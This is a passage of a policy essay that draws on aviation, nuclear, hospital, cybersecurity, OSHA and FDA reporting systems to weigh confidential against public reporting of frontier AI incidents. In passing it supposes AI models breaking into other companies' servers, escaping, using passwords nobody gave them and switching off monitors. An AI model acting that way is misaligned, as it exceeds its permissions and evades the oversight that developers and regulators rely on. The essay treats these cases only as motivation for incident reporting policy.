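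*The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a paper written to promote confidential reporting, describes other weaknesses in these company programs. Worries about legal liability can distort an airline's investigation even when reporters have some immunity. A company may also suppress findings that make it look bad or help a competitor. Unless it shares its reports with a national system, nobody else learns from them. An AI developer's internal reporting channel would have the same problems, and they would probably be worse because there is no equivalent of ASRS to pass reports to.

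Railroad workers have a closer copy of the aviation system. NASA and the Federal Railroad Administration run the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which the railroad agency began testing at a few sites in 2007. Workers who reported a close call got protection from discipline, and local teams of union, management and government representatives studied the reports and proposed fixes. Evaluators followed the sites over time and reported improvements at some of them. But the railroads had volunteered, and relations may already have been improving at railroads where managers and unions could agree to join. Each site also got secrecy, protection from discipline and a new problem-solving team at the same time, so the trial is encouraging about the combination but, like the Danish evidence, doesn't show how much secrecy contributed by itself.

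The European Union has since made a similar combination compulsory. Under Regulation 376/2014, people who work in aviation must report specified kinds of events and can report others voluntarily. According to *Reporting culture*, a page by the Finnish regulator Traficom, an occurrence includes anything that could endanger an aircraft or a person if nobody corrected it, so many near misses count. Authorities may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only from a report, and employers may not penalize the reporter for it. Neither protection covers willful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

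Access works differently in Europe than in the American system. The regulation lists "interested parties", including airlines, manufacturers and safety researchers, who can ask for information from the shared European database. They must show why they need it, use it for safety and protect it. Passengers and journalists get published summaries. This shows that lawmakers can set a level of access between closed and public for a whole industry, although it doesn't by itself show that reporters remain as candid when more people can read what they write.

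Opponents of immunity worry that it protects people who deserve punishment. The psychologist James Reason partly agrees in his foreword to GAIN's guide, faulting the older idea of a "no-blame culture" for ignoring people who knowingly and repeatedly take dangerous risks. But he adds that organizations that have tried to separate culpable acts from blameless ones generally judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If so, promising not to punish honest mistakes gives up fairly little. Immunity also needn't leave an incompetent controller in place. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that a Danish employer can retrain a controller or even withdraw certification after a report, as long as the purpose is safety rather than punishment.

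### The nuclear industry's private reports

The nuclear case is closer to AI in one important way, because it is companies that share the information. US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects its members' plants, rates them and circulates reports on what has gone wrong. The ratings and reports stay within the industry, apart from what INPO shares with the regulator.

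This secrecy is unusual because the people a plant's managers most want to impress can see how it is doing. Executives learn how their plants compare with others, and they have a strong reason to press the weaker plants to improve, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. An operator can therefore face real pressure without publicity. Outsiders can't see the ratings, so it is harder for them to judge whether that pressure is enough.

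The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, tried to get some of INPO's reports from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) under the Freedom of Information Act. INPO had given the NRC the reports voluntarily, on the condition that the agency not release them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. sided with the NRC. It held that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. The court reasoned that companies would otherwise stop volunteering such information. The government still had to meet a stricter test to withhold information it had compelled a company to provide.

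The group objected that the NRC had the power to demand these reports, so a regulator and an industry could keep information from the public by agreeing that the industry would hand it over voluntarily. The court replied, in effect, that the Act doesn't require an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, arguing that the new test removed an independent judicial check on whether the company's customary secrecy was reasonable.

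I think the objectors had the better argument about incentives, whether or not they read the statute correctly, because a rule that depends on a company's own habits gives the company a reason to be secretive. The case is limited evidence about reporting, because the court relied on a plausible but untested prediction that INPO would share less if its reports became public. The prediction also applies mainly to voluntary reports. A frontier developer that is legally required to report a critical safety incident can't lawfully stop reporting because of publicity, although it can write less.

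### How much of this applies to AI

The aviation evidence applies most directly to engineers and other staff at AI companies. An engineer who disabled a monitor by mistake, or who watched a colleague do so, is in a position much like a pilot's, and might well tell an independent body what she wouldn't tell her employer or a regulator. But the FAA can promise a pilot immunity because it controls the license he is afraid of losing. AI engineers don't need licenses, and they mostly have to fear their employers. To protect engineers who report, a government would have to restrict what employers could do, as the European aviation rules already do. A promise of secrecy from the agency receiving the report would help only if the details didn't identify the engineer.

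The evidence is much weaker for companies than for individuals. Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" among voluntary systems run by an agency that doesn't regulate the industry, and they may well be right. But its immunity is for people, and the case for waiving a pilot's suspension doesn't easily extend to waiving a penalty for a company that let a model break into someone's servers.

Aviation and AI differ even more in how incidents are detected. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that controllers and radar operators can see what an aircraft is doing without a report, whereas an AI oversight body that relies on developers to volunteer evidence has no such view. Accascina replied that the Shared AI Findings Exchange, an industry proposal for pooling reports, would at least provide a common record, which is true but doesn't answer the objection. Immunity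 is worth very little to a developer that is confident nobody saw the incident, just as it is to the pilot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting caught.

Aviation investigators can also check what a reporter tells them. In Denmark they collect radar and voice recordings before interviewing the controller, so they don't depend on the report being complete. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparable material for an AI agent, which includes message histories, records of tool use, and changes to the agent's memory. When the agent runs on the developer's own systems, the developer holds nearly all of this. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but the paper notes that this period could run out before anyone recognizes an attack that built up slowly. An AI regulator that copied aviation's secrecy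 without getting access to logs would have to rely on whatever account the company chose to give.

NASA can delete a lot of detail and still see patterns, because it receives some 10,000 reports a month and the same problem tends to turn up again. There are too few frontier developers to produce that many reports, and their serious incidents may have little in common, so an AI agency would lose more with each detail it deleted.

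The Danish law's requirement that two parties report the same event looks like its most useful feature for AI. A government could require cloud providers, outside testers and affected organizations to report incidents involving a frontier model, and reduce the developer's penalty only if the developer also reported. The developer would then have to consider that someone else might report the incident, even if the government published nothing. This would work best for incidents that reach other people's systems, because the only witnesses to a near miss inside the developer's own test environment are likely to be its employees.

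## Evidence from hospitals and cybersecurity that confidentiality is not enough

For years, US law has given strong protection to hospitals' safety reports and to companies that share information about cyberattacks. Yet hospitals still miss a lot of harm, and the government's main automated channel for cyber warnings now depends on a few contributors. Both cases are closer to AI than aviation is in one respect, because the protection covers organizations as well as the people who work for them.

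### Two tracks for medical errors

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) proposed requiring hospitals to tell their state government about medical errors that caused death or serious injury, and making the results public. Errors that did little or no harm would be reported to voluntary systems, and people suing a hospital could not demand those reports.

The committee that wrote the report disagreed about secrecy. Some members wanted to protect everything, because the threat of lawsuits makes people hide errors. Others thought the public had a right to know and that lawsuits were a legitimate way to hold people responsible. As a compromise, the public would learn about cases of serious harm, while reports of less serious ones would stay confidential. The Institute of Medicine explained that even a report of serious harm would not become public when it was filed. The state would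 investigate first and then release its findings, so that the information was accurate.

An AI regulator could copy this fairly easily. If a model broke into another company's systems, the report would go on the public track, while a near miss that engineers caught in testing would go on the protected one. But keeping reports of minor incidents secret would give developers one more reason to play down serious ones.

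Critics quoted in Relias Media's *Mandatory reporting proposal is scaring risk managers* worried that mandatory reports would reach plaintiffs' lawyers and that staff would hide their errors. The Institute of Medicine, by contrast, described serious events as "easy to identify and hard to conceal".

Congress created a protected track for hospital safety reports in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. State laws already shielded many hospitals' internal reviews of errors, but a hospital could lose that protection by sharing a review with anyone else. The act lets hospitals send safety reports and analyses to a patient safety organization, a body that meets federal criteria and studies reports from many hospitals. Federal law makes this material privileged and protects it more broadly than most states did, according to Relias Media's *Patient Safety Act Offers Peer Review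 Protections*. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still use the record to sue.

The privilege is not fully dependable, because courts have applied it unevenly and some states favor disclosure. Florida, for example, gives patients a right to incident records, which Relias Media says plaintiffs have used to look for evidence. Still, hospitals across the country got a protected way to report incidents. Congress never created a nationwide public reporting system, and by October 2018 only 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report patient harm to them.

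### How much harm hospitals miss

A hospital can't tell from its own incident reports how many incidents went unreported. To measure this, the inspector general of the US health department used an earlier study in which nurses and doctors had searched the medical records of 780 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2008 and found 302 cases of harm. For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspectors asked the 195 hospitals involved whether their incident reporting systems contained those cases. Hospitals answered for 293 of them, and their systems had captured 40 and missed the other 86%.

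Serious harm was no more likely to be reported than lesser harm. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, which doesn't fit the idea that such events are hard to conceal.

The inspectors asked hospital administrators to explain each missing report. For 62% of all events, the administrators said that staff probably hadn't thought the event was reportable. Often staff saw no error, or regarded the harm as minor or as a normal side effect. Another 25% were the kind of event that staff usually reported. For these, the administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report.

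Managers at the 34 hospitals the inspectors interviewed said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of the hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. Hospitals often train staff to look for falls, and staff reported every fall in the sample. They reported only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, a common cause of harm.

If the administrators were right, most of these nurses and doctors never considered whether to report, so promising them confidentiality would have made no difference.

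The administrators did not list fear of punishment, but that is weak evidence that it didn't matter, because an administrator is unlikely to tell a federal inspector that staff fear their managers. The 86% may also be somewhat too high, because some hospitals may have withheld reports from the inspectors to keep them confidential or to avoid liability.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients who left the hospital in October 2018. This time hospitals had missed about half of the harm, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of the 266 events hospitals answered for, they had missed 49%, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%. Hospitals had therefore captured between 35% and 51%.

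Much of the improvement may have come from looking harder for harm rather than from the 2005 act. The second count also included surveillance systems other than incident reports. Hospitals had most often caught the harm by reviewing medical records (54% of captured events) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), and neither method requires anyone to admit a mistake. The timing is still consistent with an effect of the act, since the government issued its detailed rules for patient safety organizations only in November 2008, just after the first group of patients went home.

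A legal duty to report didn't solve the problem either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the 94 events that hospitals had definitely captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, but they reported only 5. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. In the earlier round, hospitals had reported only 3 of 35 reportable events, mostly because they hadn't identified the rest. In the later round they knew about the harm, but confusion over the rules was probably part of the reason they didn't report it. One hospital, for instance, didn't report an infection because it thought the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

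The inspectors could not include reports to patient safety organizations in their figures for voluntary reporting, because the 2005 act protects that information. Hospitals may be sending these organizations many useful reports, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find out.

### Protected cyber warnings that stopped arriving

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn each other and the government about attacks. Companies mostly share "indicators", technical traces such as the address of a server that attackers are using. The act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims. It also exempts the indicators from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use them against the company that shared them.

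Those protections now depend on short-term renewals. The act expired at the end of September 2025. It has lapsed twice since it took effect, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). As of early December 2026 it is in force, but it will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035, DiMolfetta reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

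In 2016, the government set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free channel for passing these warnings around quickly. The yearly figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
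| 2018 | 4.4 million | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 18 | 87 |

The number of threat indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. In a 2024 report, the inspector general attributed the falling participation partly to the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The other big cause was that a single federal agency stopped sharing indicators after having supplied about 9 million.

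The legal protections were in force throughout these years, so a change in protection can't explain the fall. But most of the missing indicators came from a government agency, which didn't need protection from private lawsuits. The participant numbers are better evidence about companies. The number of participants outside the federal government, including companies, state governments and foreign partners, fell from 252 to 117 in two years.

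The recovery in 2024 depended largely on one cybersecurity company, which joined in March and supplied more than 8 million of the 10.3 million items. The inspector general also asked 135 participants what they thought of the channel, and only 10 replied. Those 10 found it useful, though people who answer a survey about a service probably like it more than those who don't.

The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value. DHS OIG (2022) found that the program made limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing. Companies also have other ways to share information. Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* summarizes a joint report in which several inspectors general took a more favorable view of sharing under the act as a whole.

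Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" while the act lacked a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. That seems plausible, since a company that already has agreements and software in place has less reason to reconsider sharing than one whose lawyers are considering it for the first time. But the protections mostly remained in force during the period he described, so his impression doesn't show what would happen without them.

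An indicator is also much easier to share than an AI incident report, because it describes what an attacker did and usually reveals little about the mistakes of the company that detected the attack. If companies lose interest in sharing even indicators, legal protection alone is unlikely to get them to explain how their own model escaped.

### When lawyers want nothing in writing

Secrecy can also make a report worse, because a company may have to limit what it writes down to keep the document out of court. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied this in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) by interviewing more than sixty people involved in responding to cyberattacks, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers.

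After a breach, a company's lawyer often hires the outside investigators so that their work counts as help with legal advice or an expected lawsuit, which a court may treat as privileged. But the company could lose the privilege if the investigators seem to be doing ordinary repair work or if too many people see their findings. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers therefore often tell investigators not to write a full report, or to leave out recommendations, and restrict which of the company's own staff can see the results. Written recommendations are especially risky because if the company ignores one and suffers another breach, the next plaintiff can cite it.

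Notification laws may still require the company to tell customers that someone took their data, but the engineers who have to prevent the next breach may learn what went wrong only from a phone call.

Defenders of privilege reply that companies would write even less without it, because no company wants to pay for a frank account of its own failures that its opponents can use in court. They can also argue that cautious lawyers want fewer documents because the protection is too weak. In 2020, for example, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over investigators' report on its breach after concluding that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway.

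The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and that lawyers have a clear reason for them, but they can't show how often a missing report led to another breach or what companies would have written under a different rule. Still, the defenders' reply mostly supports a different kind of privilege from the one companies now rely on. If protection depends on a lawyer running the investigation and on few people reading the findings, it discourages the company from using those findings. A privilege for safety analysis, like the one hospitals have, could let engineers read the report without exposing it in court. It would still need to be reliable, which the hospital privilege hasn't always been.

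AI developers may well start an investigation of a dangerous model the same way, with lawyers and outside specialists. If the lawyers have already made sure that nobody wrote down the cause, a regulator will gain little by promising to keep the final report confidential.

### What else makes reports useful

People have to recognize an incident before they can report it. The hospital inspectors recommended a list of reportable events in 2012, and in 2025 they were still asking federal agencies to agree on definitions of harm. A frontier developer could give its staff examples, such as a model using a password nobody gave it or switching off a monitor, and say that these count as incidents even if they cause no damage. Without examples, an engineer who sees such things every week may treat them as normal, much as hospital staff did with catheter infections.

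The form should be easy to fill in, but the regulator also needs a narrative of what happened. People who run medical reporting systems told the Institute of Medicine that the narrative is the most valuable part of a report, and that they would rather have good information on a few cases than poor information on many. A short first report followed by questions would meet both needs. California's four required items are enough for the first report, but someone at the agency then has to call the developer and ask what happened.

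Reporters also need to see that someone uses what they send. Of the 40 events that hospitals had captured in the 2012 study, 28 led to an investigation and 5 to a change in policy. Of the 48 captured events that inspectors had enough information about in the later study, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. A nurse could reasonably conclude that filling in the form was a waste of time.

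The Institute of Medicine described a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pilot that trained staff at a small sample of hospitals to recognize and report problems with medical devices, and gave them quick feedback. The hospitals submitted more reports, and the reports were better. The pilot changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether training or feedback did more. Paying for reports was less promising. In another experiment, it increased the number of reports only while the payments lasted.

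Too much secrecy can get in the way of feedback. If an AI agency can't tell anyone what it learned from a report, the engineer who filed it may never find out whether it led to anything. The agency could at least tell the engineer what it did in response.

Finally, some organizations will report only if they have to. In the late 1990s the FDA received about 235,000 reports a year of suspected harm from medical products. About 90% came from manufacturers, which had a legal duty to report. Doctors could report voluntarily to an agency that had no power to discipline them, and people still thought they reported too little. (The comparison exaggerates the difference, because some doctors told the manufacturer, which then told the FDA.)

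Penalties may also help, based on the 2025 hospital figures. Medicare can cut payments to hospitals that fail to report certain infections. Hospitals reported 4 of the 9 captured events covered by Medicare's rules, but only 1 of the 8 covered by state rules. These numbers are far too small to establish that penalties help, and even with payments at risk, hospitals failed to report more than half of the events.

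A penalty for not reporting also requires someone who can find unreported incidents. The health inspectors could find them because they had the patients' medical records, not just the hospitals' reports. An AI regulator could do something similar by choosing a random week of a model's logs, having its own staff look for incidents, and checking which ones the developer had reported. It could keep every report confidential and still learn what share of incidents went unreported.

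## What publication does to safety, and what secrecy costs

A regulator that keeps every report confidential can still count incidents and fine companies, but publication lets others, such as customers, workers and competitors, act on a company's record too. In several industries, companies became measurably safer once the public could see their failures. How much safer depended on who read the record and what those readers could do about it.

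### Pressure on the named company

The cleanest comparison of private and public warnings comes from an experiment on spam email. A company that sends a lot of spam often has computers that hackers control, so its spam volume is a rough sign of weak security that outsiders can measure without its help. He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?*, sorted 7,919 American organizations into groups of three by industry and size. One organization in each group heard nothing. The second got a private email with its spam volume, some of the internet addresses sending it and its rank among its peers. The third got a similar email that also said anyone could look up its results on a public website.

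Brooks writes in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity* that the private reports had no effect over the next six months. Among the organizations on the public website, the 25% that had been sending the most spam cut it by a third, while the rest changed little. Both groups had received much the same technical information, so publicity probably explains the difference.

The result for the worst quarter warrants some caution because it covers only part of the sample. Cleaning up infected computers is also cheaper than redesigning an AI model's safeguards. Zhuang, Choi and colleagues later found in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness* that spam fell at Asian firms after a similar campaign, but they gave every treated firm both the emails and the public listing, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

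The experiment is evidence against relying on an AI regulator to tell each developer privately how it compares with its rivals. Unlike the researchers, however, a regulator may be able to fine a company that ignores the email.

### Deterring other companies

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. The releases went to local newspapers and the trade press. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so employers couldn't easily aim to stay below it.

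A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that its name is more likely to appear in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this comparison to study how publicity affects other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers. Later inspections of these neighbors found about 2.3 violations each when the penalty was just below the cutoff for publicity, and 0.4 fewer when it was just above.

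OSHA's offices didn't follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing the drop of 0.4 violations at the cutoff by 0.24 gives roughly 1.7 fewer violations per press release, a 73% reduction. For comparison, an ordinary inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

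The 73% estimate is imprecise. The standard error in Johnson's appendix implies a 95% range of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the true drop could be closer to 20%. The effect also weakened with distance, to about 0.7 fewer violations when the comparison covered everyone within 50 kilometers. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, while Johnson's 2017 draft conservatively estimated at least 40. Even at 40, a press release would cost far less than the equivalent inspections. The draft also found that nearby workplaces had fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents after a press release.

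After a press release, violations of the rules that the named workplace had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection, as did violations of all other rules. This looks more like a general effort to avoid trouble than a response to learning which rules OSHA was enforcing. Within 10 kilometers, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations where unions were relatively strong and to no improvement where they were weak. Johnson argues that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions if they have some bargaining power. Most AI engineers have no union, but their skills are scarce, so threatening to leave might give them similar power.

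The evidence on the named workplaces themselves is weaker. Their violations also fell, but when Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the estimated drop was less than half as large and could easily have been due to chance.

This kind of deterrence requires incident reports to name the company involved. Developers that receive only an anonymous technical lesson won't see how bad publicity harms a company, so they will have less reason to look for weaknesses of their own.

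### Customers, investors and insurers

US mine operators already had to report injuries to the federal mine safety agency, which posted the records on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made publicly traded mine owners repeat this information in their financial reports, where investors would look. They also had to file a prompt notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission whenever a mine received an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach.

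Hans Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to make these filings with mines whose owners didn't. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the filings led to about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries. Productivity fell by 0.9%. That drop makes the safety improvement more believable, because owners who merely recorded fewer injuries would have had no reason to produce less.

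Whether investors caused the change is less certain. Christensen and colleagues found that the median share-price reaction to a safety citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when the company disclosed it in one of the prompt filings. After an imminent danger order, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much if the company had made such a filing. But Olsen et al. (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, found no market reaction to coal companies' mandatory safety disclosures, and little evidence of one even after most fatal accidents. Managers may have expected a reaction that usually didn't come, or disliked signing off on a list of injuries every quarter.

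In either case, a government website is not enough by itself. Posting AI incident reports on a page that only specialists visit may have much less effect than requiring developers to show the same facts to their investors or business customers.

Ordinary shoppers may not punish a company for a data breach it discloses. In 2014 Home Depot, the American hardware chain, admitted that thieves had stolen 56 million of its customers' card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, reasoned that angry customers could switch most easily where a rival Lowe's was nearby. They used 20 weeks of debit card sales to compare 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, and found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost business.

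Hydari and colleagues' evidence cannot support their conclusion that breach disclosure laws may be ineffective. Their main sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 15% fall. The figures for customer visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. However, the comparison would miss customers who stayed away from both kinds of store equally, perhaps by buying less or paying in cash.

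Business customers have more at stake and more staff to follow the news. Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, describes a flavoring manufacturer that Starbucks stopped buying from a week after OSHA issued a press release about it. This is only one case, but frontier developers that sell to banks and hospitals may resemble the flavoring manufacturer more than they resemble Home Depot.

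Insurers could in principle put more pressure on a developer than either, by raising its premiums after an incident or refusing to insure it. None of these studies measured whether they do. An insurer can demand a company's safety records privately before agreeing to a policy, so it depends less on publication than a customer does.

### Warnings to people at risk

Publication can reduce harm even when it doesn't shame anyone, because people who know about a danger can protect themselves. Between 2003 and 2018 every US state passed a law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. People who are notified can close accounts or freeze their credit, and companies may invest in security to avoid having to notify them.

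US states adopted data breach disclosure laws in different years, so *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet have one. It used identity theft reports that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and adjusted for lasting differences between states and for national trends. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

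*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) extended the analysis to about twenty years of laws and examined their provisions separately. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends until then.

| What the law requires or allows | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic notice to the people affected | 3–5% fewer |
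| Lawsuits by the people affected | 3–5% fewer |
| Notice to a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| Notice even if the stolen data were encrypted | About 10% fewer |
| Notice even if the company judges the risk to be low | About 5% more |

In the third row, telling a regulator did more than telling the public, which suggests that publicity isn't the only thing that works. The result doesn't clearly favor confidentiality, because some state attorneys general publish the notices they receive. But regulators can investigate and recover damages, which a customer usually can't.

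The increase in the last row may mean that people who receive many harmless warnings start ignoring them. Or the letters may have made people more likely to report thefts they would otherwise have let pass. If an AI regulator published every trivial incident, its readers might likewise stop paying attention or blame AI for problems they had previously overlooked.

Greenwood and Vaaler, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws. This result is hard to interpret because many breaches enter the statistics only because the law forces companies to disclose them, so a law that worked could still make the recorded number go up. Romanosky and colleagues described this problem in an earlier draft of their study, and counted identity thefts instead to avoid it.

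### Scrutiny of the regulator

Published records also let outsiders judge the office that is supposed to act on them. In 1989 Congress required US bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders, which tell a bank what it must fix. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that once the orders were public, the regulators issued more of them, intervened sooner and relied more on warning signs that the public could also see.

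The same law, passed after a wave of savings and loan failures, made other changes, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. But Kleymenova and Tomy found that regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers, a pattern that a general change in banking law wouldn't obviously produce.

The orders also became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate. The officials who wrote them became more guarded once the public could read them, even though they weren't confessing to anything. A developer describing its own failure would have more reason to be guarded.

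Publicity hurt the banks. In a 2020 version of the study, summarized in Chicago Booth's *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, banks that received an order after the change were 36–45% more likely to fail than banks that received one before it, as depositors withdrew their money. They also failed nearly nine months sooner. In related work, *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, Kleymenova and Tomy found that the deposits went mostly to neighboring banks and came back in the years after the order ended. Closing a bank early can limit the damage if it would have failed anyway, but a run can also destroy a bank that would have recovered. Customers can't drain an AI company's funds overnight as depositors can drain a bank's, but a regulator might still reasonably wait until a serious weakness is fixed before publishing it.

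### The device reports that surgeons couldn't see

The FDA keeps a public database, called MAUDE, of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Doctors and safety researchers search it for patterns. For about two decades, under a program called alternative summary reporting, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic spreadsheets of problems it considered well understood to an internal database, instead of filing a separate public report on each one. The FDA sensibly wanted to spare its reviewers thousands of nearly identical reports, but it could have published the spreadsheets.

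In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents to the internal database since 2016. Many involved surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue inside the body. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal one received nearly 10,000. A surgeon whose stapler had jammed could have searched the public records and concluded that the problem was rare. Many device safety specialists didn't know the internal database existed, and a former FDA commissioner said he hadn't known either.

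That same month, the FDA wrote to doctors that it had received reports of 366 deaths involving staplers since 2011. It then ended the program and, in June 2019, released the old data, which covered 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory category. The FDA had held the stapler reports for years, but it took the most visible steps only after outsiders learned of them. It might have acted eventually without the story, and a device report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm.

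The surgeons choosing a stapler and the researchers who could have counted the failures needed the information most. Confidentiality kept it from both groups, even though most of what they needed was a number and the name of a device. Even if an AI regulator keeps the narratives confidential, it could avoid this mistake by publishing how many reports it holds, of what kinds and about which models, so that people at least know what to ask for.

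### When publication makes things worse

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon, adjusted for how sick the patients were. But a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses, and can protect a low published death rate by declining to operate.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). Using Medicare records, they compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those in other states, before and after the report cards appeared. Bypass operations shifted toward healthier patients, while sicker patients had worse outcomes and cost more to treat. Some patients ended up at hospitals better suited to them, but Dranove and his colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least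 in the short run.

Supporters of the report cards could cite the fall of about 40% in New York's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery between 1989 and 1992. Some of that fall may have come from better care, since hospitals with poor scores had good reason to look at what they were doing wrong. But surgeons could also have lowered the rate by turning away patients with risks the adjustment missed, so we can't tell from the published numbers alone how much care improved.

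An AI developer could improve its score in a similar way. If a regulator published each company's number of near misses, a developer could reduce its own by building better safeguards or, more cheaply, by running fewer of the difficult tests that reveal near misses.

Vaccine reports show that readers can also misunderstand raw data that nobody has manipulated. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System accepts reports from anyone and publishes them with names removed. James Laidler, a doctor, once tested it by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and staff removed it only after contacting him and getting his permission.

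Most reports are sincere, but even an accurate report of a death after vaccination doesn't show that the vaccine caused it. If 1% of a population dies each year and 100 million of its members get a vaccine that does nothing, about 83,000 of them will die within a month of the injection. During the Covid-19 pandemic, opponents of vaccination repeatedly presented the number of deaths in the database as the number of people the vaccines had killed.

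The same database has also helped officials find real dangers. In 1999 they suspended a new rotavirus vaccine after only 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants, and later research confirmed the link. Officials noticed the pattern themselves, so the success came from collecting the reports rather than from publishing them.

People could easily misread AI incident counts in much the same way. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them, and a company with a hundred times as many users will probably have more of nearly every kind of incident. A regulator could reduce the confusion by publishing usage figures alongside incident counts and marking which reports it has checked. Neither step would stop someone who wants to mislead, but journalists and researchers would have an official figure they could use to correct misleading claims.

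### What these studies can't tell a regulator about self-reports

OSHA's press releases describe what its own inspectors found. Government inspectors also issued the mine citations, officials wrote the bank orders, and outside researchers measured the spam. In each case, someone other than the company recorded the failure, so the company couldn't keep it out of the news by saying less, and its main way to avoid bad publicity was to fail less often.

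These studies mostly measure how publicity affects the care organizations take. An AI incident report depends much more on the developer's own account, so publishing it can also make the developer less forthcoming, as in the earlier model of a company's choice to report. We therefore shouldn't assume that publishing developers' self-reports would produce anything like the 73% improvement Johnson found near workplaces that OSHA publicized.

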